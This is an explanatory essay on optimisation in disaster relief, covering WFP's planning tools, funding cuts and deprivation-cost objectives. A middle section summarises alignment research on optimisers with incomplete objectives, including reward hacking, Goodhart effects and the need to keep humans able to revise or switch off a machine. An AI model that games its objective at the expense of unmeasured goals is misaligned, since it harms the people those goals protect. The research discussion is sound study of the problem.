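*UN World Food Programme*, a paper on the agency's analytics, reports the largest figure, total savings of more than $150 million. These are the agency's and its partners' own estimates, and each depends on what the old plan would have cost. To guard against inflated savings, WFP staff run the current plan through Optimus and check that the result matches the budget before they look for a cheaper plan.

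Optimisation can increase spending. In Bangladesh, WFP staff used Optimus to test whether refugees could buy an adequate diet with the cash they received. WFP reports that the results showed a need for fortified cereals, and that donors agreed to pay each person another $0.50 a month. By then the agency had used Optimus in 44 operations.

### When saving money feeds more people

The argument for efficiency is that a lower cost per person lets an agency reach more people on the same budget. An agency with budget B that spends c on each person can reach B/c people. If it cuts c by a share s without changing what each person gets, the number of people it can reach rises by a share s/(1 − s). The 12 per cent saving in Iraq allows about 14 per cent more recipients, which Peters and colleagues put at 109,000 people.

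Transport and handling often cost more than the food, so reducing those costs can save a lot of money. In Nigeria, WFP paid an average of $0.36 for a kilogram of sorghum, but delivering it to recipients raised the full cost to $0.86. Wheat was a third cheaper to buy but cost $0.87 once delivered. A planner who looked only at purchase price would have chosen much more wheat, although sorghum was the most cost-effective cereal there across all the nutrients considered.

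Cutting costs helps an agency reach more people only if money is what limits the operation. A cheaper shipping contract would not have released the water standing in FEMA's yards in Puerto Rico, and the bottleneck at Port-au-Prince was the shortage of airfield slots. In such cases an agency may need to spend more to reach people sooner. Donors can also restrict how an agency uses their money, so money saved in one programme can't always buy food in another.

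An agency can also lower its cost per person by dropping people who are expensive to reach, without getting any better at buying or moving food. Suppose it has $100,000, and feeding one person costs $10 at the port and $40 in the hills. It could feed 4,000 people at the port and 1,500 in the hills, at an average of about $18 each. If it dropped the hills, it could feed 10,000 people at the port and report a 45 per cent fall in cost per person. A cheaper contract that took $1 off everyone's cost would save only $5,500 but leave nobody out. Telling the two kinds of saving apart requires comparing plans that serve the same people. Iraq's new ration passes this test because it was cheaper for the same recipients.

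Leaving out the hills would still feed more people if the port really has 10,000 people in need. As with the three towns, how strongly this supports leaving them out depends on whether need is equally urgent in both places.

Spare stock is also easy to cut to save money. Food held for a hurricane that doesn't arrive looks like waste in that year's accounts. Selling it or shipping it elsewhere would feed more people now but slow the agency's response to the next storm. A cost objective that covers only the current month assigns no value to holding stock for later storms.

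### Funding cuts in 2025 and 2026

WFP now has to use its planning tools with far less money. The agency expected a budget of $6.4 billion in 2025, down from $10 billion in 2024, according to UN News' *Humanitarian funding cuts pushing millions into hunger* (2025). It cut the number of people it planned to feed in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that October from 2.3 million to 600,000. In Somalia, the number of people it helped fell from 2.2 million the previous year to 350,000 in November. For the first time in nearly a decade, it had no contingency stock in Haiti for the hurricane season.

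For 2026, WFP (2025) planned to help 110 million of the 318 million people facing crisis levels of hunger or worse, at a cost of $13 billion. By November 2026 it had received about half of that. Its plan for 2027 covers 91 million people at a cost of $12 billion (Reuters, *UN cuts food aid target despite looming hunger crisis*, 2026).

The reported savings are worthwhile but small compared with these sums. WFP thinks SCOUT could eventually save more than $25 million a year. At the 2027 plan's average of about $132 per person, $25 million would help about 190,000 people for a year, but it is only about 0.4 per cent of the $6.5 billion missing from the 2026 appeal.

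The cuts also expose a gap in the equal-ration constraint. It protects everyone on the recipient list, but people set the number of recipients in each place, nᵢ, before the solver runs. If managers remove a district from the list, nᵢ and the required delivery both fall to zero, and the plan still satisfies the constraint. Optimus can inform this choice. For Yemen, its builders produced a table showing that $55 million a month would feed four million people with the current ration, or five million with a ration that met 80 per cent of their energy needs. Managers must still choose between the two options and decide who should be on the list.

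Shortages can still affect hard-to-reach places most, even without an optimiser. In October 2026, WFP cut the number of people it was helping in Gaza from 1.6 million to 1.1 million, halved food rations, and reduced daily hot meals from 250,000 to 150,000. Anews' *UN food agency cuts Gaza assistance by one-third amid funding shortages* (2026) reports that families in hard-to-reach areas, including those near the line marking Israeli army control, would receive meals every other day instead of daily. People made this decision because money was short, and danger or blocked access may have influenced it as much as cost.

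### Why few research models reach the field

Most published relief models never become working tools. Peters and colleagues often saw humanitarian applications fail after a pilot because the data were too hard to collect or keep up to date. They built Optimus around data that WFP was already gathering for budgets, payments and reports, and made many of the inputs optional. Staff still spent the first three years assembling the data by hand in Excel. WFP automated the process in 2018 and 2019, and the system now combines hundreds of data sets every night.

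Researchers also tend to study one part of the problem at a time, such as where to put a warehouse, while a country office has to choose the food, the supplier and the route together. Many aid workers doubted that anyone could model their operations. The model builders found that it helped to show local staff an unrestricted plan, because the staff could point out its faults and see the next version improve. The builders often recommended a small change to the existing ration instead of the mathematically best ration, because a country office was much more likely to carry out the small change.

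The tool leaves out some features that researchers value. One is robust optimisation, which looks for plans that still work if prices or travel times turn out worse than expected. WFP's builders put it on hold because decision-makers found the resulting plans hard to understand. Staff instead use their best estimates and test what happens when those estimates change. During the southern African drought of 2016, the cheapest plan was to buy about 30 per cent of the food on international markets. That share rose to 40 per cent if local and regional prices rose by 10 per cent, and to 78 per cent if they doubled. Overseas purchases could take up to two months longer to arrive, so Peters and colleagues advised WFP to start shifting to them at once.

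By 2026 the agency was also using modelling tools to redesign its logistics networks. Its chief data officer, Magan Naidoo, said that reliable data are often missing in hard-to-reach and conflict-affected areas, and that only about 3.5 per cent of humanitarian staff have expert knowledge of AI. *AI is an accelerator, not replacement for humans* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that some staff have experimented with AI tools without institutional safeguards.

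Other projects try to make remote places easier to reach, which would reduce their disadvantage when planners minimise cost. WFP already uses amphibious trucks in Sudan, South Sudan and Uganda, and is preparing to test a version that an operator can steer from a safe distance. Field trials in Uganda are due in 2028, according to Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026). The project's coordinator, Armin Wedler, said the truck could drive itself, but a human must stay in control because hungry crowds can suddenly surround an aid vehicle.

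## Why leaving a goal out of the objective is costly

In the three-town example, omitting deliveries to C from the objective was enough to leave that town without water. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) examines how general this kind of loss is. The paper is about artificial intelligence, but its mathematics covers any optimiser whose objective omits something people value.

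### A model of an incomplete objective

A person in this model values L attributes of the world. The state of the world, s, lists the amount of each attribute, and the person's utility, U(s), rises with every one. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. Resources are limited, which the model expresses as R(s) ≤ 0, where R also rises with every attribute. Once all the resources are in use, raising one attribute means lowering another.

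The person has to act through a machine. Because nobody can list everything that matters, the machine's objective function includes only J of the L attributes (J < L). The objective rises with each attribute it includes and does not depend on the others. The machine changes the world gradually, within the resource limit, and the value of its objective eventually approaches its upper limit, or grows without bound if it has none.

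Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four amounts, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only two attributes and the other two fall to zero, the included pair can reach about 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, utility rose at first and later fell below its starting level, whichever pair the objective included.

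### Where the optimiser settles

By Theorem 1, if a machine settles at a single state, every attribute left out of the objective is at its floor in that state. Suppose one of them were still above its floor. The machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. The objective would rise, so the machine had not yet settled.

The three towns can serve as a test. Let m be the number of truck-hours saved out of 480, and c the number of loads sent to C. Town A is the cheapest to serve and keeps its full 60 loads, so B and C share the other 40. Each load that goes to C instead of B takes 8 extra hours, which gives the resource limit:

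m + 8c ≤ 200

A cost-only objective includes m but not c. As expected from the theorem, the solver's plan sets c to its lowest allowed value, zero, which lets m reach 200.

The objective also leaves out deliveries to A and B. Those towns still get water only because a separate constraint requires all 100 loads to leave the depot, and the theorem assumes no such constraint.

Theorem 1 does not prove that anyone is worse off, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out. If C had a good well of its own, sending it no water might be the right decision.

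### When losses have no limit

Theorem 2 gives the exact condition for unlimited harm. For every level of utility u, however low, the set of all states that satisfy the resource limit and have utility of at least u, ignoring the floors, must be compact. A compact set includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually run out of resources or end up with utility below u.

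The condition holds if and only if every incomplete objective can do unlimited harm, in the following sense. Take any u, any continuous objective that rises with each attribute it mentions, and any unmentioned attribute. There is then a threshold such that, if the floor of that attribute lies below it, optimisation brings utility down to u or lower. (If the objective approaches its maximum only from time to time, utility keeps returning to such levels instead of staying there.)

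The proof that compactness leads to this harm uses the same trade as before. Compactness guarantees that, among the states worth at least u, one has the highest objective value. From that state, the machine can lower the unmentioned attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one. The new state has a higher objective value than every state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. The low floor leaves room for this reduction in the unmentioned attribute.

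Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to check. It uses an attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂R/∂sᵢ)

Compactness follows under three conditions. Utility and resource use must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. Each extra unit of an attribute must use at least some fixed amount of resource. Each attribute's sensitivity must never rise as the attribute grows, and must shrink towards zero. Saved truck time plausibly meets this last condition, because the first hours saved let drivers sleep, while the thousandth is of little use.

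### What carries over to relief

Deliveries to C cannot fall below zero, so the unlimited losses in Theorem 2 do not apply to relief, but the worst case is still a town without water. Neth's 2026 philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* raises this problem in general terms. Compactness excludes every utility function that has a lowest value, yet an incomplete objective can clearly do harm even when losses are limited.

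Neth adds that a high floor can stop the damage early. In one example, utility is the sum of two attributes, and the machine raises one while the other falls to zero. Utility ends at about 4.25, which is a loss if both attributes started at 3 but a small gain if both started at 2.

Neth therefore proposes another condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute left out of the objective is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Theorem 1 then implies that optimisation will end in a state worse than the starting one. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, so an agency can use it without putting a number on suffering.

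A made-up example helps show how much depends on the starting plan. Suppose each saved truck-hour is worth 1 and c loads delivered to C are worth 80√c, so the first loads matter most.

| Plan | Loads to C | Truck-hours saved | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 25 | 0 | 400 |
| Current plan, well run | 4 | 168 | 328 |
| Cost-only | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Current plan, badly run | 4 | 8 | 168 |

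Switching from the well-run plan to the cost-only plan loses 128. Switching from the badly run plan to the cost-only plan gains 32, because ending the waste is worth more than the four loads C loses. Neth also compares the cost-only plan with the best possible plan, which is better by 200 here. An agency would gain by finding and using the complete objective if doing so cost less than 200.

Neth's conclusions concern the long run and do not show how fast the harm arrives. In disaster relief it can arrive quickly, because a solver can reach its final plan in one calculation and the trucks may leave the same morning. The stock is finite, but the solver can leave C out without first allocating all of it. If the objective stays the same and the roads stay bad, remaking the plan every day will leave C out each time, and its residents will go another day without water.

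The assumption that every attribute competes for the same resource is more doubtful. Suppose a helicopter can carry 10 loads to C, and the objective counts only truck-hours. The best plan under that objective sends all 10, because each one saves a 4-hour truck journey to B. Serving C and saving truck time can also be compatible if engineers clear the road. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that economists distinguish between these cases by calling tasks substitutes if effort on one makes the other harder, and complements if it makes the other easier.

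A narrower claim than Theorem 2 still holds, and it is still serious. If deliveries to C use truck time that the objective rewards saving, and no constraint protects C, the optimiser will cut those deliveries to the lowest level allowed. The resulting plan is worse than the current one whenever Actual Balance holds.

### Limiting side effects

One remedy in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* is to stop the machine from changing anything its objective leaves out. The objective is the person's true utility with every unmentioned attribute fixed at its starting value. If the machine keeps those attributes constant, any rise in the objective raises true utility by the same amount. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain hard to hold constant a long list of things that nobody has written down.

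Researchers have looked for general measures of impact that don't need such a list. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two. Relative reachability penalises actions that make other states harder to reach, and attainable utility preservation penalises actions that greatly change how well the machine could pursue a set of other goals. The paper builds on attainable utility preservation and adjusts how strict the penalty is during use, which gives formal guarantees on how often the system breaks its limit.

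According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), side-effect methods typically penalise departures from a baseline, which is often what would happen if the machine did nothing. After an earthquake, doing nothing leaves C without water, so a method using this baseline would not penalise a plan for skipping C. A baseline from before the earthquake would include C's usual deliveries, but these may be far too small for its new needs.

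*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out another gap: attainable utility preservation protects the machine's own options. A depot that skips C today still has all its trucks and routes tomorrow, so its options are intact while people in C go thirsty. The paper instead lets the machine pursue its own objective only within a constraint based on the recipients.

### Revising the objective at intervals

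People can also check the results at regular intervals and then change the objective or switch the machine off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this is not enough by itself. A machine might raise its objective by destroying a great deal of something the objective leaves out for a tiny gain in something it includes. The only safe policy with such a machine is to switch it off at once.

They therefore assume an efficient machine, which lowers unmentioned attributes only to free resources for the mentioned ones. At each review, the person picks the J attributes with the highest sensitivities and fixes the others at their current values in the objective. By Theorem 3, any efficient change that raises this objective also raises true utility, provided the state stays close enough to the current one. In the illustration above, saved hours have a sensitivity of 1 and deliveries to C have a sensitivity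 of 5/√c, which is 2.5 at 4 loads. If the objective can mention only one attribute, it should be deliveries to C until the town receives 25 loads, when the two sensitivities are equal.

The guarantee lasts from one review to the next only if the machine changes the world slowly enough. If it changes the world at a speed of at most ε and is reviewed every δ units of time, the whole region within a distance εδ must be safe in the sense of Theorem 3. A relief optimiser can easily exceed this limit by cutting C's deliveries from 20 loads to none overnight. Capping how far any town's deliveries can fall between plans would slow it down.

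Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a stronger result by combining both remedies. At each review, the objective mentions only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the machine keeps the others constant. The process then converges to the best possible state. All the proofs for revision assume compactness and smooth functions with diminishing returns and non-decreasing marginal costs. People must also remain able to change the objective.

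Neth objects that this kind of revision requires people to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, when they usually use a proxy because they can't. The objection is weaker for relief deliveries, because an agency can count the loads sent to C even if it can't measure the suffering there. Neth suggests stopping whenever things get worse and then looking for a better proxy. This only requires knowing whether things are getting better or worse, but it doesn't guarantee improvement. Harm may also appear late or have another cause. If conditions in C worsen after an aftershock, for example, staff may not be able to tell how much of the change is due to their plan.

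### Goodhart's law and incomplete contracts

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the intended goal as G = M + ξ, where M is the measure and ξ is the discrepancy. In the harmless case, pushing M up also takes G to its maximum, but in the strong case it takes G to its minimum. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful as extreme discrepancies become more common. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, one reason the measure and the goal separate is that they compete for resources. In an ordinary week, a plan that saves truck-hours may also bring water sooner, because shorter routes do both. After the roads to C fail, however, the optimiser can save the most truck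 time by not going there.

Contracts have the same weakness as objective functions, because the people who write them can't foresee every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws this comparison and notes that human contracts are supported by an external structure. A haulier whose contract mentions only the price per load may still ask what to do about a town without water, because people expect hauliers to ask and a court might too. An optimiser has only its objective and constraints. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a complete contract for an AI system as practically infeasible, because nobody can list every possible outcome. Relief planners have an easier task in one respect, since they can list the towns and write a rule for each.

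### Partial neglect, wrong weights and limited optimisation

Unmeasured goals don't always fall to their minimum. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts a 1991 economic model in which workers shift effort towards tasks that are easy to measure. The paper's agent has a fixed budget of effort and responds partly to its score and partly to the true goal. It gives unmeasured tasks less effort than it should, but cuts them to zero only in some cases. Suppose two tasks matter equally, only one is measured, and returns on effort follow a square root. If the score and the true goal have equal influence, the unmeasured task gets 20 per cent of the effort instead of 50. The three-town programme cuts deliveries to C more severely because every load there takes the same 8 extra hours, so the first load is no easier to justify than the last.

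Adding the missing goal doesn't guarantee a good plan either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that include every goal but trade them off at the wrong rates. Suppose some plan is bad for people and lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of plans in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. Then maximising some objective that rewards every goal will still produce a plan at least as bad. In the three-town example, an objective of m + wc rewards each load to C with w points. On the frontier this equals 200 + (w − 8)c, so C still gets nothing if w is below 8. Cross and colleagues prove that such objectives exist but don't estimate how likely designers are to choose one.

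A further problem is that saving truck time is a means of helping people, but the cost-only plan treats it as the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which even a small reward for an intermediate goal makes the best-scoring policy stay there and never reach the final goal. The cost-only plan similarly saves 200 truck-hours but has no use for them.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed objective must contain a very large amount of information to be safe for a highly capable agent. Their main proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. This assumption fits relief poorly, since two plans that differ by one truckload are usually about equally good. They also prove a result they call Goldilocks' law, which says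 that a rough objective can still improve results if the agent stays close enough to a harmless default policy. Limiting the optimisation may therefore reduce the damage from an omitted goal.

An exact solver removes even the last load to C, while a rough heuristic might leave a few by accident. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) argues more generally that the quality of the proxy matters more as capability increases, and that an incomplete criterion can cause failure without any deception. Keeping a new plan close to the current one limits how much the solver can take from C in one step, but this helps only if the current plan already serves the town.

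## Putting a price on human suffering

An objective that combines the benefit of a delivery with the cost of its fuel must measure both in the same unit. *On the Appropriate Objective Function for Post-Disaster Humanitarian Logistics Models* (Holguín-Veras, Pérez and colleagues, 2013) proposes using money for both. It defines deprivation cost as the economic value of the suffering people endure because they lack a good or service. After a disaster, it recommends minimising social cost, which is logistics cost plus deprivation cost, instead of logistics cost alone.

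Their argument comes from welfare economics, which studies how the way resources are divided affects people's well-being. A large disaster can destroy the market for water, and the suffering of people without it is then a cost that no price reflects and the relief agency does not bear. In *Inventory-Allocation Distribution Models for Postdisaster Humanitarian Logistics*, Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras (2016) developed the proposal into a full planning model. They stress that every delivery has an opportunity cost, because supplies that end the wait in one place leave people elsewhere still waiting.

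### Why the cost rises ever faster

Deprivation cost depends on deprivation time, which is how long a person has gone without the good. Each further hour adds more to the cost than the hour before, because people can usually cope with a short shortage but not a long one. A few hours without water make a person thirsty, and a few days can be fatal. Van Steenbergen, van Heeswijk and Mes (2023), in *The Stochastic Dynamic Post-Disaster Inventory Allocation Problem with Trucks and UAVs*, use a formula from Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras:

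γ(δ) = e^(0.065δ) − 1

Here δ is the number of hours without supplies and γ is the cost for one person. The cost is about 3.8 after one day, 21.6 after two and 106.8 after three, or 28 times the one-day cost.

Over a whole operation, the objective adds up three amounts:

social cost = logistics cost + Σ P × γ(each wait that a delivery ends) + Σ P × γ(each wait still open at the end)

P is the number of people waiting. If the agency can meet every need on time, nobody waits and the formula reduces to logistics cost. The planner does not have to choose a level of service in advance, because the solver calculates how short the waits can be with the trucks and stock available.

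### Two villages and one truck

In this invented example, two villages of equal size share one truck, which makes one food delivery a day for six days. Both villages last had food on the day before the first delivery, and a delivery resets the wait to zero for the village that receives it. A round trip to the near village takes 2 hours, and a round trip to the far one takes 8.

One plan serves the near village every day for six days. The near village has six one-day waits, while the far village waits all six days and is still waiting at the end. The other plan alternates between the villages, starting with the near one. The near village waits 1, 2 and 2 days for its deliveries and has been waiting one more day when the plan ends, and the far village waits 2 days three times. The table gives each plan's total deprivation cost under three ways of costing a wait, with one person in each village.

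| Cost of a wait | Near village daily | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| Days waited | 12 | 12 |
| Days waited, squared | 42 | 22 |
| Exponential formula | 11,636 | 116 |

If cost equals the days waited, the plans tie at 12. Travel cost then decides between them, and the far village gets nothing. As with the three towns, a uniform penalty for unmet need would not change this. Squaring the days breaks the tie, since the six-day wait alone contributes 36. Under the exponential formula, the plan that neglects the far village costs about 100 times as much as the plan that alternates deliveries.

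This result depends on counting any wait still open at the end. Otherwise, serving the near village daily would score 6 with or without squaring the days, because the far village never gets a delivery to end its wait and so would add nothing to the total. Alternating would score 11, or 21 with squaring. Moreno, Alem and colleagues (2018), in *An effective two-stage stochastic multi-trip location-transportation model with social concerns*, go further and assign the maximum deprivation cost to any need that stays unmet to the end. Without this rule, a shortage on the last day would add less to the total than a shortage on any other day.

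A fixed end date also creates a flaw that counting open waits doesn't fix. The sixth delivery changes neither total, because a wait that ends on day 6 counts the same as one still open on day 6. A solver could therefore send the last truck to the near village, or cancel it, without increasing the calculated suffering. Replanning each day with a later end date avoids this.

### Asking people what a wait is worth

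Waiting times for emergency water have no market price, so researchers have used surveys to estimate the curve. In contingent valuation, they describe a situation and ask people how much they would pay to avoid it. Holguín-Veras, Amaya-Leal and colleagues (2016) applied this method to drinking water in *Econometric estimation of deprivation cost functions*, which they describe as the first attempt to estimate the economic value of suffering caused by the lack of a critical supply. The cost rose nonlinearly with the wait, and according to Moreno and colleagues, an exponential curve fitted best.

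Later studies used choice experiments, in which people choose between options that differ in price and waiting time. Suppose someone is equally happy to pay $6 for water today or $1 for the same water tomorrow. Avoiding that day's wait is then worth $5 to them. With many such choices, a researcher can estimate how strongly price and waiting time each put people off:

value of an option = −a × price − b × f(t)

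Here, t is the waiting time and f is the shape of the curve. Dividing b by a converts waiting into money, so the deprivation cost is (b/a) × f(t).

Cantillo, Serrano and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete choice approach for assessing deprivation cost in humanitarian relief operations*, gave a survey of this kind, about a basket of basic supplies, to people living in parts of Colombia affected by floods and earthquakes. The estimated cost rose faster the longer people waited, and it also depended on their social and economic circumstances.

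Macea, Amaya and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating economic impacts of water deprivation in humanitarian relief distribution*, studied choices about buying water under different degrees of deprivation and found that the benefit of timely delivery was considerably larger than the water's normal market price. An agency that valued a lost delivery at that price would therefore underestimate the harm, even if it recorded the loss perfectly.

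The shape of the curve differs between studies. *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (2024) describes a survey on interrupted water supply in which a Box-Cox function fitted best. This function is based on a power of the waiting time, with the exponent estimated from the data. The choice of curve matters most for long waits. If cost rises with the square of the number of days, a six-day wait costs 36 times as much as a one-day wait. Under the exponential formula above, it costs about 3,100 times as much. Two curves that nearly match on the first day can therefore lead to very different priorities for a village that nobody has reached for a week.

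### How much the choice of function matters

*Deprivation Cost Function Analysis Through Disaster Relief Supply Model* (2026) compares seven published functions in the same model of relief stocks. The choice of function changed the total cost of managing the stock by up to 99.9 per cent. The level of service also varied widely between functions, so the choice affected how much relief people would get. The difference in cost alone would not have shown this, because doubling every price doubles the total without changing the plan.

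In *A Novel Approach to Include Social Costs in Humanitarian Objective Functions*, Diehlmann, Hiemsch and colleagues (2020) report that published functions for water or food kits can differ by a factor of three or more during a crisis. They show the effect with an invented case. A plane carrying water for 800 people can land in city A, where 600 of them live, or city B, where the other 200 live. Trucks then carry the rest of the water to the other city, 200 kilometres away. The road from A to B allows only light, slow trucks, so landing in A doubles the cost of road transport but gets water to the larger city first.

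| | Land in A | Land in B |
|---|---|---|
| Road transport | €560 | €280 |
| Deprivation cost | €1,114 | €1,377 |
| Social cost | €1,674 | €1,657 |
| Social cost if deprivation cost triples | €3,902 | €4,411 |

Under Moreno and colleagues' function, landing in B is better by €17, but with a function three times as high, landing in A is better by €509. An increase of about 6.5 per cent would be enough to reverse the choice. The example starts close to a tie, so it exaggerates how often a small error matters, but a factor of three would also change many decisions that are less close.

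The height of the curve determines how much an agency should spend on transport to shorten waits. An error in the height does not change the choice between two plans that cost the same to carry out, because tripling the deprivation cost of both leaves their order unchanged. When the trucks are already paid for and the agency is deciding who should go first, the curve's shape (straight, squared or exponential) matters more.

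Diehlmann and colleagues conclude that, in theory, every study should estimate a function for the specific good and location it covers, but this takes a lot of time and effort, and many researchers avoid it. The paper cites a review that found 31 studies that considered deprivation costs, most of which replaced the original definition with something simpler, such as the number of missing goods.

### Planning when supply and demand are uncertain

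Van Steenbergen and colleagues tested deprivation costs in a simulated response in which neither the incoming supplies nor the demand was known in advance. A planner decides every six hours for about a week what to send from a central warehouse to each district. One case uses data from 13 districts damaged in the 2015 Nepal earthquake. Demand depends on the number of damaged houses, and the cost of a truck depends on distance, slope and how many roads the district has.

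The table compares three ways of planning in the Nepal case. The first solves the model again every six hours with the latest information. The second is a rule of thumb that sends all available stock to the district with the highest deprivation cost. The third can also use cargo drones, and estimates future costs from earlier simulations.

| | Coverage | Deprivation cost | Transport cost | Longest wait |
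|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks, repeated planning | 86% | 10,744 | 26,427 | 32 hours |
| Trucks, rule of thumb | 98% | 73,328 | 19,095 | 84 hours |
| Trucks and drones, learned estimates | 91% | 8,816 | 21,648 | 26 hours |

The rule of thumb has the highest coverage and the lowest transport cost, but its deprivation cost is almost seven times that of repeated planning. It sends trucks to only one of the 13 districts at a time, so some people wait more than three days. A manager who compared the three plans only on coverage and transport cost would choose the one that is worst for the people waiting.

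Adding drones cut both transport and deprivation costs by 18 per cent, mainly because small loads could reach several districts early. Sending a truck half empty is expensive, so a planner with only trucks tends to fill one for a single district while others wait. In another test, the planner had enough supplies at first but ran short later. In the early days it made larger, cheaper shipments, even if another district had to wait, because it could probably serve that district in the next round.

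Even under the plans that minimised social cost, districts with high demand and cheap transport received relatively more supplies and suffered less deprivation, because the formula multiplies each wait by the number of people waiting and then adds the cost of the truck. The curve limits how long a small, remote district waits, but such a district can still wait longer than others. The Nepal results also depend on a borrowed curve, since the researchers used the same formula as Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras instead of estimating one in Nepal.

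Moreno and colleagues studied the 2011 floods and landslides near Rio de Janeiro, which killed more than 1,000 people. Their model chooses relief centres and vehicles before a disaster, then plans deliveries for many possible scenarios. They report that including deprivation costs produced plans that would deliver aid faster and divide it more fairly between areas. As in Nepal, these results come from computed plans and do not show that people in a real disaster suffered less.

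### Deprivation costs compared with simpler penalties

A penalty for each unit of unmet need is much easier to use because it requires no survey and keeps the model linear. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras turned to heuristics after none of the three methods they tried could solve their full model, partly because the benefit of each delivery depends on all the earlier ones.

Moreno and colleagues found a way to keep most of the simplicity. They divide time into blocks of a few hours and calculate g(n), the cost of waiting n blocks, for each possible wait before the solver starts. The model counts how much need has waited one block, two blocks and so on. Need that has waited three blocks incurs g(1), then g(2) − g(1), then g(3) − g(2), which add up to g(3). The curve can be steep enough to fit the data, but the solver handles only fixed numbers. The researchers still need heuristics because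 vehicles come in whole numbers.

Penalties can also rise with waiting time. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras accept that such penalties can lead to the plan with the lowest social cost if they match the deprivation cost function and the model includes waits that are still unresolved at the end. A well-chosen rising penalty is therefore effectively a deprivation cost. In practice, however, a modeller may simply pick the penalty, whereas a deprivation cost is supposed to come from evidence about the people affected.

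Adding up unmet need also treats missed meals as a backlog that a later delivery can clear, and no penalty rate corrects this. A model that does so could rate one huge delivery on day 6 as highly as six daily ones. But a person who has gone three days without food can't eat three days' worth when the truck arrives, and the missed meals have already done harm. Chang and colleagues also criticise the backlog assumption, and propose a deprivation cost function for need that changes from day to day.

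### Objections to pricing suffering

Willingness to pay depends on the ability to pay. In the choice model, *a* measures how much people mind parting with a dollar. Richer people usually mind less, so *b/a* is higher for them even if they suffer no more than others. An optimiser that used a separate curve for each neighbourhood could therefore send water to the rich first, which would violate impartiality.

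Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras give everyone the same curve, on the grounds that relief groups rarely have detailed data about individuals after a disaster. This stops differences in income from affecting priority within one operation. But the curve's height still depends on the incomes of the people surveyed, so an agency that used a different curve in each country might spend less on speeding up aid to a poorer one. Analysts can correct for this by weighting answers by income. If one household earns $4 a day and offers $2, and another earns $40 and offers $20, both have offered half a day's income, so the analyst can count the offers as equal.

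Survey respondents also usually have the supplies they need when they answer. Someone with a working tap may have little idea what the third day without water is like. Cantillo and colleagues reduced this problem by surveying people in places that disasters had affected, some of whom may have remembered a shortage. Surveying people during a shortage would capture the experience better, but it would be hard to justify asking thirsty people to name a price instead of giving them water. Diehlmann and colleagues also doubt that decision-makers would have time for a survey after a disaster. Another problem is that respondents can't offer more money than they can raise, however desperate they expect to be.

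Some estimates use a physical limit as well as people's answers. The *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* gives the example of death after five days without water. This limit sets when the worst outcome occurs, but researchers still have to decide what cost to give it. Macea and colleagues argue that ignoring deprivation, or valuing it wrongly, will send resources to the wrong places. A cost-only objective still involves guesswork, because it in effect prices every wait at zero.

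Irreversible harm is harder to fit into the formula. Most of these models assume that a delivery returns the deprivation cost to zero, as if the recipients had never gone without. But a child may recover from one day of hunger and suffer lasting damage from a week of it. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras call lasting costs hysteretic and recognise that they are the more general case, but leave them out because the calculations are already difficult. The total still includes the cost of the first wait, so avoiding that wait lowers the total. In the next shortage, however, the model gives people weakened by the first no more priority than healthy people.

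Their model's treatment of death would also need close supervision in practice. Once a place has gone without a good for longer than a person can survive, a constraint forbids further deliveries of that good there, on the assumption that nobody is left to use it. If villagers had found a spring that the agency didn't know about, the model would stop sending water to living people. An agency could guard against this by sending someone to check for survivors before the software stopped deliveries.

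The most basic objection is that a price allows suffering to be traded against fuel. Suppose, for the two villages, that the objective is to minimise truck-hours plus a price for each squared day of waiting. Serving only the near village takes 12 truck-hours and results in 42 squared days of waiting. Sending one of the six deliveries to the far village, on day 3, takes 18 hours and results in 26. Sending two, on days 2 and 4, takes 24 hours and results in 22. If a squared day is priced below 0.375 truck-hours, the far village gets nothing. It gets one delivery at prices between 0.375 and 1.5, and two at higher prices.

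A steep curve makes complete neglect much less likely. With squared days, the far village gets at least one delivery if a one-day wait counts as more than 22.5 minutes of truck time. With the exponential formula, it only has to count as about 7 seconds. The curve protects much less against short delays, so the optimiser may still delay the far village's delivery by an extra day to save fuel.

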